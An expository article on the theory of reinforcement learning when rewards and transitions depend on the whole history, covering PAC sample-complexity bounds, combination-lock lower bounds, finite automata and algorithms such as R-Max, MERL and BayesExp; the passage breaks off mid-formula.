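# Reinforcement learning when rewards and transitions depend on the whole history: what can and cannot be learned with guarantees

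## Histories, states and what a PAC guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent picks one of A actions, and its environment responds with one of O possible observations and a number, the reward. The agent does not know in advance how the environment responds, and has to find out enough about it to collect as much reward as possible.

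The history is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. In the most general case, the next observation and reward may depend on all of it. Most of the theory assumes instead that the agent can see a current state containing everything about the past that still matters. Many ordinary tasks break this assumption. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the robot sees only current requests and deliveries, two moments that look the same can call for different actions. A learner that ignores this may end up always making coffee or never making it, depending on how often people ask and how large the penalty is for making it.

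A policy is a rule that, in general, assigns to each history an action or a probability for each action. Its value is its expected total reward, and there are two usual ways to keep that total finite. In the episodic setting, the environment restarts after every H steps, and the value is the expected total reward from one episode. In the discounted setting, the interaction never ends, but a reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as a reward now, for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100, and a reward about 69 steps away counts half as much as a reward now. In discounted bounds, 1/(1 − γ) plays roughly the same role as H in episodic ones.

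### Why the Markov property makes learning cheap

A Markov decision process (MDP) is an environment with S visible states in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. This is the Markov property. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard consequences. Some optimal policy looks only at the current state, so the agent can throw the rest of the history away. The optimal value V* satisfies the Bellman equation,

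V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all s′. An agent that knows r and P can solve this by value iteration: guess V*, put the guess into the right-hand side, take the result as the new guess, and repeat. Each round shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ or better, so about 1/(1 − γ) rounds, times a logarithm, are enough. A round costs about S²A operations.

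An agent that does not know P has to estimate it, and the Markov property makes this easier. The agent needs statistics for only SA state-action pairs, and it can visit the same pair many times. Each visit gives a fresh sample from the same distribution. After n visits, the estimated probability of a given next state is within about √(log(1/δ)/n) of the true value, with probability at least 1 − δ.

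Without the Markov property, the agent might need separate statistics for each history, and it has nothing to average for a history it has seen at most once. In an endless run no history ever recurs, since each one is longer than the last. Restarts make repeats possible, but the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. With A actions and O observations there are (AO)^t histories of t steps, even ignoring rewards, which is over a trillion for two actions, two observations and 20 steps.

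The number of visits needed depends on how errors in estimated probabilities affect the value. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012) gives an example with two states, no choices and one unknown transition probability p that is larger than γ. An error of e in the estimate of p causes an error of about e/(1 − γ)² in the value, because the mistake repeats over the whole effective horizon. To estimate the value to within ε, the agent therefore needs e below about ε(1 − γ)², which by the square-root rule takes about log(1/δ)/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) visits. A sharper inequality uses the low variance of events with probability close to 1 to reduce the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ to 1/(1 − γ)³. The best bounds for whole MDPs also have this third power.

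An agent can only gather accurate counts for the state-action pairs it tries, so it needs a reason to explore. R-Max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) provides one by assuming that unknown pairs are rewarding. The agent keeps a model of the whole MDP in which every pair starts out "unknown" and leads to a fictitious state that gives the maximal reward forever. It follows the best policy in this model and records what happens. Once it has tried a pair often enough, it marks the pair "known", replaces the fictitious values with the observed frequencies, and recomputes the policy. If the current policy almost always stays among known pairs, the model predicts its results accurately. Since the model overestimates the value of everything else, the policy must also be close to the best in the real MDP. Otherwise, the policy has a fair chance of reaching an unknown pair and learning about it. This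 can't keep happening for long, because there are only SA pairs to learn.

### Three forms of the PAC guarantee

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Under a PAC guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy is within ε of the best after a bounded number of samples. The δ is needed because unlucky data can mislead any learner, and the ε because finite data can't determine probabilities exactly. The number of samples is called the sample complexity, but theorists use that term for different counts, and a bound on one is not necessarily a bound on another.

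For an agent in a single endless run, a PAC guarantee usually limits the number of suboptimal steps. Let V*(h) be the best value achievable after history h, and V^π(h) the value of what the learner will actually do from there. A step is suboptimal if V*(h) − V^π(h) > ε, and the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the whole infinite run contains at most N such steps. These steps can fall anywhere in the run. An agent may act well for a million steps, reach a situation it has rarely encountered, and start making mistakes again. The comparison also starts from the agent's current history, so the count leaves out the lasting damage from earlier mistakes. An agent that drives off a cliff on the first day, and then lies at the bottom where every action is equally useless, takes no further suboptimal steps.

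For MDPs, Lattimore and Hutter proved that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than about SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · log(1/δ) suboptimal steps. R-Max needs up to S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), ignoring logarithms, according to the comparison that Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give alongside an algorithm of their own that reaches the lower bound when ε is very small. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, widened the range. Their algorithm, which rewards the agent for visiting pairs it is unsure about, makes at most about

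SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) + S²A/(ε(1 − γ)²)

suboptimal steps, again up to logarithms. The first term dominates, and the bound is essentially the best possible, once ε is below 1/(S(1 − γ)). For coarser accuracy a gap remains, and Chen and colleagues still described the discounted case as not fully solved in November 2026.

Someone who wants to stop training and use the result needs to know instead how many steps must pass until every later policy is good. This makes most sense with episodes, where "good" can mean good from the start of an episode. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) formally defines a closely related guarantee, in which the learner decides when to stop and returns one policy. If it then sticks to that policy, all its later policies are good. The theory of finite MDPs is more complete for this kind of guarantee. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved in *Settling the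 Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that SAH³/ε² episodes are enough, up to logarithmic factors, for every ε between 0 and H. A matching lower bound shows that no learner can do better in the worst case. With 10 states, 4 actions, episodes of 20 steps and ε = 1, the formula gives 320,000 episodes, before constants and logarithms.

Their proof bounds regret, the total reward the learner loses over K episodes compared with an optimal agent. Regret grows no faster than about √(SAH³K), so the average loss per episode is at most about √(SAH³/K), which falls to ε at K = SAH³/ε². A policy picked at random from the K policies has an expected loss equal to the average, and with probability at least 1 − δ its actual loss is at most 1/δ times the average. Such episodic results don't directly bound the number of suboptimal steps in an endless run because, as Zhang, Zhou and Ji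 note, an episode can be within ε of optimal overall and still contain steps that are not.

In the remaining setting the learner cannot experiment. It has a fixed data set produced by another policy, the behaviour policy, and the question is how large the data set must be for the learner to compute a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the behaviour policy never delivered coffee, the learner cannot work out from its logs what a delivery is worth, however large the data set. Bounds of this kind therefore include a measure of coverage, typically a concentrability coefficient, which is roughly the largest ratio between how often a good policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that when this coefficient is infinite, reliable improvement is impossible without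 further assumptions.

### Samples, computing time and the word "polynomial"

Sample complexity counts the learner's interactions with the environment, while computing time counts the operations it performs on the data it collects. Both are manageable in a finite MDP, but even there an algorithm can have low sample complexity and still need a lot of computing time. Zhang, Zhou and Ji discuss an earlier algorithm with a good sample bound that needs on the order of SA²/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) operations at every step, while theirs needs a constant number. This is possible because a learner with unlimited computing time can test every candidate model against the same data, without new interactions for each one.

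An exponential lower bound on samples is therefore a stronger negative result than a proof of computational hardness. If a problem needs exponentially many samples, it also needs exponential time, since the learner has to at least read them. If a problem is merely hard to compute, a small data set may still be enough to determine the answer, but there is no known fast way to compute it. Proofs of computational hardness usually rest on the assumption that some other problem is hard, whereas lower bounds on samples generally need no such assumption.

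In both cases "efficient" conventionally means polynomial, which for discounted MDPs means bounded by a polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/(1 − γ) and log(1/δ). Doubling S may then multiply the bound by two, four or eight, but the bound cannot double with every added state.

How useful a PAC guarantee is depends on which parameters its bound is polynomial in. Any environment with episodes of H steps, however it depends on the past, becomes an MDP if we treat each history as a state, because the current state then contains everything about the past. The bound SAH³/ε² therefore applies, and it is polynomial in S. But S is now about (AO)^H, so with two actions, two observations and 20 steps, the bound is several quadrillion episodes at ε = 1. The same guarantee is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the length of the episode, and the dependence on episode length is what matters in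 practice.

Finite MDPs show a milder version of the same effect. The factor H³ in the episodic bound comes partly from letting the total reward grow as large as H, and partly from letting the transition probabilities change from step to step, which gives the learner H times as many to estimate. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the transitions the same at every step and caps the total reward at 1. Its bound is SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε episodes up to logarithms, with no H. An earlier bound without H was exponential in S.

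### Finite automata

Treating every history as its own state is wasteful when most of the differences between histories don't matter. For the coffee robot, all that matters is whether an order is outstanding. A finite automaton makes this precise. It is a machine with Q states, one of them the starting state, that reads a sequence symbol by symbol and moves from state to state by a fixed rule. The symbols here are the things that happen in the environment, and the coffee automaton needs two states:

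| Current state | Someone requests coffee | The robot delivers coffee | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order pending | Order pending | No order pending, no reward | No order pending |
| Order pending | Order pending | No order pending, reward 1 | Order pending |

The automaton ends up in one of two states, however long the history is. Two histories that lead to the same automaton state are interchangeable for predicting future rewards, so the robot doesn't need to remember which one happened. If the environment is otherwise an MDP with S states, the robot can pair the visible state with the automaton state to get a new MDP with SQ states, here 2S. Gaon and Brafman use this construction. The automaton's rule is deterministic, so a robot that knows the rule can keep track of the state without observing it.

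An automaton that counts up to k outstanding orders needs k + 1 states, so no finite automaton can count an unlimited number of them. Gaon and Brafman describe a reward that is an arbitrary function of the history as having infinite structure. Two restricted classes keep the automaton finite. Reward machines are automata that issue the reward, and in regular decision processes both observations and rewards depend on the past only through a hidden automaton.

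The robot in the example was given the automaton's table. A learner normally has to find the automaton, which is much harder than running a known one. Gaon and Brafman cite two classical results showing that identifying an automaton exactly from an arbitrary set of labelled sequences is computationally hard, and that even approximate learning in the PAC sense is intractable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Efficient methods need additional information, such as a teacher who can say whether a given sequence earns the reward and can provide a counterexample when the learner's guess is wrong.

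## A secret code of actions: why arbitrary history-dependent rewards cannot be learned efficiently

A learner with no teacher or other hint about the form of the reward has a much harder problem than the coffee robot. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the general setting for episodes of H steps, in which observations and rewards may depend on the history in any way, as long as the rewards stay within fixed limits.

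The simplest hard case has only one observation, so the learner has nothing to find out about transitions. The reward is 0 at each of the first H − 1 steps. At the last step, it is 1 if the H actions of the episode match a secret code, and 0 otherwise. The learner knows all of this except the code. An agent that knows the code gets a total reward of 1 in every episode, so the optimal value is 1.

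### Counting guesses

Suppose someone draws the code at random from the A^H possible sequences, each equally likely. Until the learner hits the code, every episode ends with reward 0, which tells the learner only that one particular sequence is wrong. A learner that doesn't randomise therefore has a fixed list of guesses: its first guess, the guess it makes if the first one fails, and so on. After k episodes the list contains at most k different sequences, so

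P(the learner finds the code within k episodes) ≤ k/A^H.

A randomised learner in effect picks one such list at random, so the bound applies to it too, because it holds for every list. The bound is on the probability of success averaged over all codes, so every learner has at least one code that it finds within k episodes with probability at most k/A^H.

A PAC guarantee requires the learner to output a good policy, which it could do by guessing the code without having found it. For ε below 1/2, a good policy must play the code with probability greater than 1/2, and no policy can do that for two different sequences. The final policy therefore counts as only one more guess, and the learner needs at least (1 − δ)A^H − 1 episodes.

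With two actions and 20 steps there are 1,048,576 codes. A 50% chance of success takes about 524,000 episodes, or six days at one episode per second, and a 95% chance takes about 996,000 episodes. Every added step doubles the number of codes, so with 40 steps a 50% chance takes more than 17,000 years at the same speed. A learner that tries the sequences in order, without repeating any, matches the bound, so no algorithm can do better.

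Random rewards make the code even harder to find. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) analyses a version in which every sequence gives a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The probability of a 1 is 1/2 + ε for the code and 1/2 for every other sequence. One success no longer identifies the code, so the learner has to play a sequence about 1/ε² times to notice a difference. The lower bound becomes a constant times A^H/ε². For two actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the paper's constant gives roughly 1.5 million episodes before the chance of failure can fall below one third.

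### One free value per history

An arbitrary reward function is a table with one entry for each history, and each entry can be set independently of the others. In the code problem, the last step alone has 2^20 entries, and the learner sees only one of them per episode. No history recurs within an episode, so the learner can see an entry again only by restarting and repeating the same actions. In an MDP, in contrast, it keeps returning to the same SA entries.

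The learner also cannot infer the remaining entries from those it has read. A sequence with 19 correct actions earns the same 0 as one with none. If the last step instead gave a reward of 1/20 for each correct action, the learner could play any sequence, change one action at a time, see whether the reward rose or fell, and know the code after 21 episodes. The code is 20 bits long in both versions, but in the all-or-nothing version a failed episode rules out only one of about a million candidates.

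Learning from logged data has the same problem. If the behaviour policy picks actions uniformly at random, a data set of n episodes contains the code with probability at most n/A^H. *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (2025) gives a variant in which the policies depend on the history. Two policies act identically except after one particular sequence of H − 1 actions, where one goes left and earns 1 and the other goes right and earns 0. An algorithm that is given only the policies' choices on the logged histories needs on the order of 2^H episodes to tell them apart, even though the only candidate model of the environment is the true one.

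Prior knowledge can shrink the search. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, considers a learner that only has to match the best policy in a given set. The number of places where a single reward can be hidden from this learner is at most the smallest of A^H, the number of policies in the set, and SA, where S is the number of visible states at each step. In the code problem all three are huge, if we count each history as a state. But if the learner knows that at most two of the 20 actions are "right" and the others are all "left", there are only 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 candidate codes.

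### From exponentially many samples to no finite bound

The bound A^H is enormous, but finite for any fixed H. If H is not fixed in advance, no finite bound can depend only on A, ε and δ. For any number of episodes N, a long enough code has more than 2(N + 1) possible values, so the learner's chance of success after N episodes is below one half.

Discounting limits the harm from any one code, because a reward far enough away counts for almost nothing. But it doesn't remove the difficulty in a single endless run, because when the environment may depend on the whole history, the learner can face a new problem at every step. Theorem 7 of *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) states that for some classes of environments, no agent has a finite PAC bound. The paper's first example is the class of all environments. For any policy, this class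 contains an environment in which the policy acts suboptimally infinitely often.

Such an environment is easy to build from any deterministic policy π. After each history, the environment gives reward 0 for the action π chooses and 1 for every other action. A learner that follows π never gets any reward, while some other policy gets 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the learner's value is 100 below the best at every step, so it takes infinitely many suboptimal steps. If the learner randomises, the environment can give reward 1 only for the action π is least likely to take. With A ≥ 2 actions, the learner picks that one with probability at most 1/A, so its value is still at most half of the best.

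This argument doesn't require the environment to react to the learner. The environment is a fixed table of rewards, and the class of all environments contains every such table, including one on which the learner does badly. Each environment is easy for a policy that happens to suit it, but no single policy has one finite bound that holds for all environments.

Allowing only environments that a computer program could produce excludes very little, and Lattimore and colleagues note that this class has no finite bound either. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) observed in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that if a program can compute a policy π, another program can run π on the current history and reward any action except the one π chooses. So every computable policy has a computable environment in which it fails.

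Their theorem concerns a goal much weaker than a PAC bound. A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall from the best value tends to zero, however long that takes. No computable deterministic policy achieves this for all computable environments. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the shortfall itself tends to zero, and no deterministic policy achieves that, computable or not. The proof for strong optimality uses two actions, "up", which gives a reward of 1/2, and "down", which gives 0. A strongly optimal learner has to stop making long runs of "down" after some time T. Now change the environment so that, after T, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". For γ = 0.99, a run of 29 is enough. The learner never makes such a run, so its shortfall in the changed environment does not tend to zero.

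Some positive results hold in the limit. Lattimore and Hutter construct an incomputable policy that is weakly optimal under ordinary discounting. It acts on the first environment in a list of all deterministic computable ones that fits the history so far, and occasionally acts at random in bursts that slowly get longer. Later work also allows for chance in the environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that the value of Thompson sampling, which draws an environment at random according to its current plausibility and acts optimally for it, converges to the best value. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) achieves the strong version for all computable probabilistic environments, provided the agent looks only a bounded distance ahead. Its agent explores more when it expects to learn more. A randomising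 learner can get around the up-and-down proof because its probability of exploring can shrink towards zero while it never stops exploring. None of these results bounds how long the learner takes to become good, and in the code problem they are all compatible with waiting for A^H episodes.

### A small hidden automaton produces the same code

It may seem that the trouble comes from allowing reward functions of unlimited complexity, and that a small automaton behind the rewards would cure it. It doesn't, because a small automaton can check the code. At each step h it needs only two states: g_h if every action so far has been correct, and b_h if at least one was wrong. Its rule is:

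- from g_h, the correct action leads to g_{h+1} and any other action leads to b_{h+1};
- from b_h, every action leads to b_{h+1};
- the correct action in g_H earns 1, and everything else earns 0.

That makes 2H states, or 40 for the code of 20 actions. The counting argument holds unchanged even if the learner knows this whole diagram except for which action is correct at each step. So no bound can be polynomial in Q, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ) alone, even though there are only finitely many automata with Q states. Bounds for regular decision processes avoid this by including additional parameters such as reachability, which is tiny here because random actions reach g_20 on average once in 2^19 episodes.

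Krishnamurthy and colleagues originally used this automaton to present their lower bound. They describe it as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state the learner sees only through noisy observations. Here the observation is just the step number, which is the same in g_h and b_h. They also show that the learner still needs a constant times A^H/ε² episodes when it is restricted to a set of policies that depend only on the current observation and the set contains the best policy. The same is true if the learner is instead given a list of A^H candidate value functions that includes the correct one.

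Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, reduced the lock to two observations and four hidden states, two good and two bad. In a good state, the correct action leads to one of the good states at random, and a wrong action leads to one of the bad states at random. There is no way back from the bad states. One good and one bad state show the first observation, and the other two show the second. The learner therefore sees a sequence of fair coin flips whatever it does, until the final observation reveals whether it ended up in a good or bad state. Getting within 1/4 of the best value with probability at least 1/2 takes on the order of A^(H−1) episodes, because H − 1 actions matter. The correct action changes from step to step, so an automaton that had to track time in its own states would again need a number of states proportional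 to H.

Having more observations than states doesn't by itself make learning easier. Jin and colleagues split one of the two observations into four random variants, giving five observations for four states, and the problem is exactly as hard as before. Observations have to carry information about the hidden state, and later results state this requirement as a condition.

### The same lock with a visible state

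If the learner can see whether it is in g_h or b_h, the code is easy to learn. The learner plays the actions it knows to be correct, tries a new action at the first step it is unsure about, and immediately sees whether that action was right. If it was, the learner continues to the next step in the same episode. Each failed episode rules out one action at one step, so there are at most H(A − 1) failures. With two actions and 20 steps, that is at most 20 failed episodes. When the state is hidden, the learner needs about half a million episodes for an even chance of finding the code.

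But the learner has to use what it sees. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a visible lock of this kind to show that careless exploration can take a number of episodes exponential in H. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018), which traces the lock back at least to Koenig and Simmons, explains why Q-learning, a standard method, fails on it. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state. If the estimates start at zero and every reward so far has been zero, they stay at zero, so the learner keeps choosing more or less blindly until it opens the lock by luck. R-Max avoids this problem by treating untried actions as rewarding.

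*Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) covers an intermediate case, where the state can be worked out from complicated observations but the learner doesn't know how at first. The test problem has 100 steps and 10 actions, and random actions earn the best reward with probability 10^(−100). A small, easily collected reward also leads the learner off the right path. Efficient learning is still possible because the observations contain the state.

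Letting the learner start some episodes partway through isn't a general remedy either, though it would help here, since a learner that started in g_20 could find the last action at once. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) gives a construction with nested locks and decoy states in which a learner with such restarts still can't find the best policy efficiently.

### Is the lock too artificial to matter?

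Few real tasks give no reward until the learner has performed one exact sequence of actions. A password prompt works this way by design. Most tasks give partial credit, and similar histories usually call for similar actions. Jin and colleagues note that the well-known earlier hardness results for POMDPs are worst-case and do not rule out efficient algorithms for interesting subclasses.

The objection is strongest against the environment that rewards whatever the policy doesn't do. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this is a single environment, about as complex as the policy, and that the world doesn't generally seem to be adversarial. They make an exception for environments that contain another learner, where each side could keep growing more complex to outdo the other.

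A random code is hard for any learner to find, so nobody has to tune the code to a particular learner. If the code is 20 random binary actions, any learner has less than a 1% chance of having found it after 10,000 episodes. Hard cases are therefore typical within this family of problems.

The lower bound limits what anyone can guarantee in advance, but it doesn't predict that learners will fail in practice. A guarantee that assumes only that rewards may depend on the history has to cover the locks, so it can be no stronger than the locks allow. A stronger guarantee needs an assumption that either excludes the locks or includes a parameter that is exponentially large for them. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) names regular decision processes and reward machines as two classes that make learning tractable. The lock belongs to both if its state is hidden,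 so the guarantees for these classes have to rely on something more than a small automaton.

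## A finite list of arbitrary environments

One way to exclude most of the locks is to limit the number of possible environments while leaving each one as irregular as before. Suppose the learner has a list of N candidate environments, each specifying the probability of every next observation and reward after every possible history. One of them is the true environment, but the learner doesn't know which. There are no restarts, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the guarantee limits the number of suboptimal steps in a single endless run.

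If every candidate is deterministic, the agent can act on the most favourable one, and *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) gives a bound of this kind for such agents. At each step the agent finds the remaining candidate with the highest achievable value from the current history and takes that candidate's best action. If the next observation or reward differs from the prediction, the agent crosses the candidate off. The true environment is always on the list, so the agent gets at least the true optimal value while the predictions hold. A step can therefore be suboptimal by more than ε only if a prediction fails soon afterwards, which for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 means within 459 steps. At most N − 1 candidates can fail, so with 100 candidates there are at most about 45,000 such steps.

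### Crossing off candidates by their returns

With random rewards, one surprising result usually doesn't disprove a candidate. Lattimore and colleagues handle this with an algorithm called MERL, for Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning. It looks ahead d = log(8/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ) steps, beyond which rewards add at most ε/8 to the value. It repeats the following procedure:

1. Compute the optimal policy of each surviving candidate, and the return that every surviving candidate predicts for each of these policies over the next d steps. Find the policy and the two candidates for which the predictions are furthest apart.
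2. If this gap is at most ε/4, play one action of the optimal policy of the first surviving candidate and go back to the start.
3. If the gap is larger, follow the chosen policy for d steps and record the discounted return R.
4. Add (1 − γ)(V⁺ − R) to the running total of the candidate with the higher prediction V⁺, and (1 − γ)(R − V⁻) to the total of the candidate with the lower prediction V⁻. Cross off a candidate if its total after E entries reaches √(2E log(E/δ₁)), where δ₁ is a small fraction of δ.

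The second step is safe because the candidates agree about every policy that might be optimal. Let μ be the true environment and ν the candidate MERL is following. Over d steps, the optimal policy for ν earns at least as much in μ as it does in ν, minus ε/4. In ν, it earns at least as much as the optimal policy for μ. The optimal policy for μ, in turn, earns at least as much in ν as it does in μ, minus another ε/4. Following ν therefore loses at most ε/2 over d steps, plus at most ε/8 for the rewards after step d.

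When MERL explores, the true environment's prediction lies between V⁻ and V⁺, so at least one of the two is wrong by more than ε/8. That candidate's total therefore tends to rise. The average of R equals the true environment's prediction, so the true environment's total is a martingale, a running sum whose next change is zero on average whatever has happened so far. By Azuma's inequality, such a sum, with changes of at most 1, rarely strays much further than √E from zero after E changes. The true environment therefore stays on the list with high probability, even though each exploration starts from a different history and may test a different policy.

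Suppose that γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, and that the two remaining candidates always predict returns of 60 and 50 for the policy under test. If the second is the true environment, the first candidate's total rises by 0.1 per exploration on average. The total reaches the threshold after roughly 3,600 explorations of 668 steps each, or 2.4 million steps. Each test could eliminate the true environment, so MERL tests a total only when its number of entries has grown by a certain factor since the last test. It also keeps separate totals for gaps of different sizes, which the proof of the bound relies on.

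MERL tests candidates by their predicted returns because no history recurs in an endless run, so it can't count transitions as R-Max does. Every candidate predicts the return, a single bounded number, from every history, so MERL can add up errors made after different histories. A candidate that is wrong only about observations that don't affect rewards may never be eliminated, but this does no harm.

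### The bound and why N stays in it

Ignoring logarithms, about 1/(ε²(1 − γ)²) informative explorations are enough to eliminate one wrong candidate. MERL can't tell which of the two candidates in an exploration is wrong, though, so a wrong candidate may appear mostly in explorations where the other one is to blame, and its total then rises more slowly. The proof shows that this can't go on for long for all candidates at once. With each exploration lasting d steps, the number of suboptimal steps is at most

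Õ( N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · log²(N/(δε(1 − γ))) )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where Õ hides smaller logarithmic factors. The count also includes steps at which MERL is following a good policy but is likely to start exploring soon. For 100 candidates, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the main factor is 100 million, against 45,000 in the deterministic case. The proof also has a constant of 65,536, which the authors made no attempt to keep small.

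As with the agent that drove off a cliff, the count leaves out lasting damage, so MERL may press a button just to find out whether it brings a large reward or ends all rewards for good. Lattimore and colleagues note that in some contrived classes an agent minimises the count by deliberately jumping into such a trap, which they blame on the criterion.

A second algorithm, BayesExp, from *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014), uses the observations as well as the rewards. It follows the policy that is optimal for a weighted mixture of all candidates, except during periods of exploration. It explores when a surviving candidate's probabilities for the next d steps differ from the mixture's by more than ε(1 − γ)/4. It then adds the square of the difference to that candidate's total, and crosses the candidate off when the total exceeds log(4N/δ²). The true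 environment passes this test with high probability because the mixture gives it an initial weight of 1/N and so soon predicts almost as well as it does. Each exploration adds at least ε²(1 − γ)²/16 to some total, so there are at most 16N/(ε²(1 − γ)²) · log(4N/δ²) explorations. The resulting bound on suboptimal steps has one logarithmic factor fewer than MERL's.

Neither algorithm can avoid the factor N. Lattimore and colleagues prove this with N candidates that are all MDPs with the same four states and N actions. In candidate k, action k is better than the others by a margin proportional to ε(1 − γ). Trying one action gives no information about the others, so the learner has to try them all, and needs on the order of N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · log(1/δ) suboptimal steps. Lattimore and Hutter strengthened the logarithm to log(N/δ), and the resulting lower bound matches BayesExp's bound except for a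 factor of log(1/(ε(1 − γ))). All the environments in the first proof are Markov, so the factor N comes not from dependence on history but from having a list on which evidence about one candidate gives no information about the rest. The locks are another such list, with N = A^H.

### Infinite classes and covers

The list can be infinite if finitely many candidates represent it well enough. Lattimore and colleagues measure the distance between two environments by the largest difference in value that any policy can have after any history:

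distance(ν₁, ν₂) = sup over h and π of | V^π_ν₁(h) − V^π_ν₂(h) |.

If N balls of radius ε cover the class, a version of MERL that keeps one total per ball has the same bound, except that the bound counts only steps that fall short of the best by more than 2ε. Each ball's total goes up by the smallest error of any environment in the ball, so the ball that contains the true environment is unlikely to be eliminated. In general, classes with no finite cover have no finite bound, including the class of all environments. For a countably infinite list, *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) gives conditions under which some agent reaches the best possible long-run reward, but it does not limit how long this takes.

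This distance is strict because it compares environments even after histories that almost never occur. Two locks with different codes are at least 1 apart, since just before the last step of one code, the action that completes it is worth 1 in one lock and 0 in the other. For ε below 1/2, no ball can contain two locks, so the cover is as large as the original list.

### How long useful lists are

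A linear dependence on N is acceptable for 100 candidates that an engineer has written down, but much less useful when the list must contain every environment of some general kind. Suppose the learner knows that the reward comes from a finite automaton with n states that reads k symbols. The automaton's table has nk entries, each of which is one of n next states, so there are n^(nk) tables. The coffee automaton, with two states and three symbols, is one of 64. For five states and four symbols there are 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13. Merging tables that differ only in how they name the states reduces this number by a factor of at most 24. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the main factor of MERL's bound is about 10^20 steps, which would take about three million years at a million steps per second.

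The same thing happens with finite MDPs, where much better methods exist. Take an MDP with 10 states and 4 actions, and round every transition probability to a multiple of 1/10. Each state-action pair then has 92,378 possible distributions, and there are more than 10^198 MDPs. This grid is still far too coarse for ε = 1. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is exponential in the number of states here, while the true dependence is at most quadratic. An algorithm that counts transitions does better because one visit to a state is evidence about every MDP on the list, whereas MERL's analysis counts the exploration needed to rule out each candidate separately. MERL might perform better than its bound on such classes, but Lattimore and colleagues left that question open.

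In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) tried to get better bounds by building environments from a set of laws. If each of twenty laws can be present or absent, they define about a million environments, and one observation that refutes a law rules out half of them.

Computing time is a separate obstacle. To find the optimal policy of an arbitrary environment, MERL has to go through every history that could follow, and the number of histories grows exponentially with d. With two actions, two observations and d = 668, that number has 403 digits. MERL also has to repeat the calculation for every surviving candidate. If the candidates are small automata combined with a known MDP, each calculation becomes an ordinary MDP problem, but there may still be 10^14 problems to solve.

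### Choosing among state representations

The list can be much shorter if it contains state representations without transition probabilities, because each representation then covers infinitely many environments. A state representation is a function that maps each history to one of finitely many states, such as the last two observations or the current state of a given automaton. The learner has a finite set Φ of representations, at least one of which turns the environment into an MDP, but it doesn't know which one or what the transition probabilities are.

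Work on this problem measures regret over T steps against the best long-run average reward, and assumes that the agent can get from any state of the true MDP to any other, which rules out traps. The first bound, in *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013), grows as T^(2/3). *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) announced a bound of order √(|Φ|T), but the proof relied on an earlier result that contained a mistake. *Regret Bounds for Learning State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Pirotta and colleagues, 2019) reported the mistake and proved a bound of that order for a new algorithm, UCB-MS. The mistake also affects *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Maillard and Ryabko, 2014), where the aim was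 to allow representations that are only approximately Markov.

UCB-MS treats every representation as if it were Markov. For each one, it computes the highest average reward of any MDP that is consistent with the data so far, and then follows the policy of the representation with the highest figure. If the rewards fall further short of this figure than they would for a learner in a real MDP, UCB-MS eliminates the representation. Like MERL, it never tests whether a representation is correct, and a non-Markov representation can stay as long as the rewards are high enough. If every representation has S states, the regret is at most about

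D·S·√(|Φ|·A·T),

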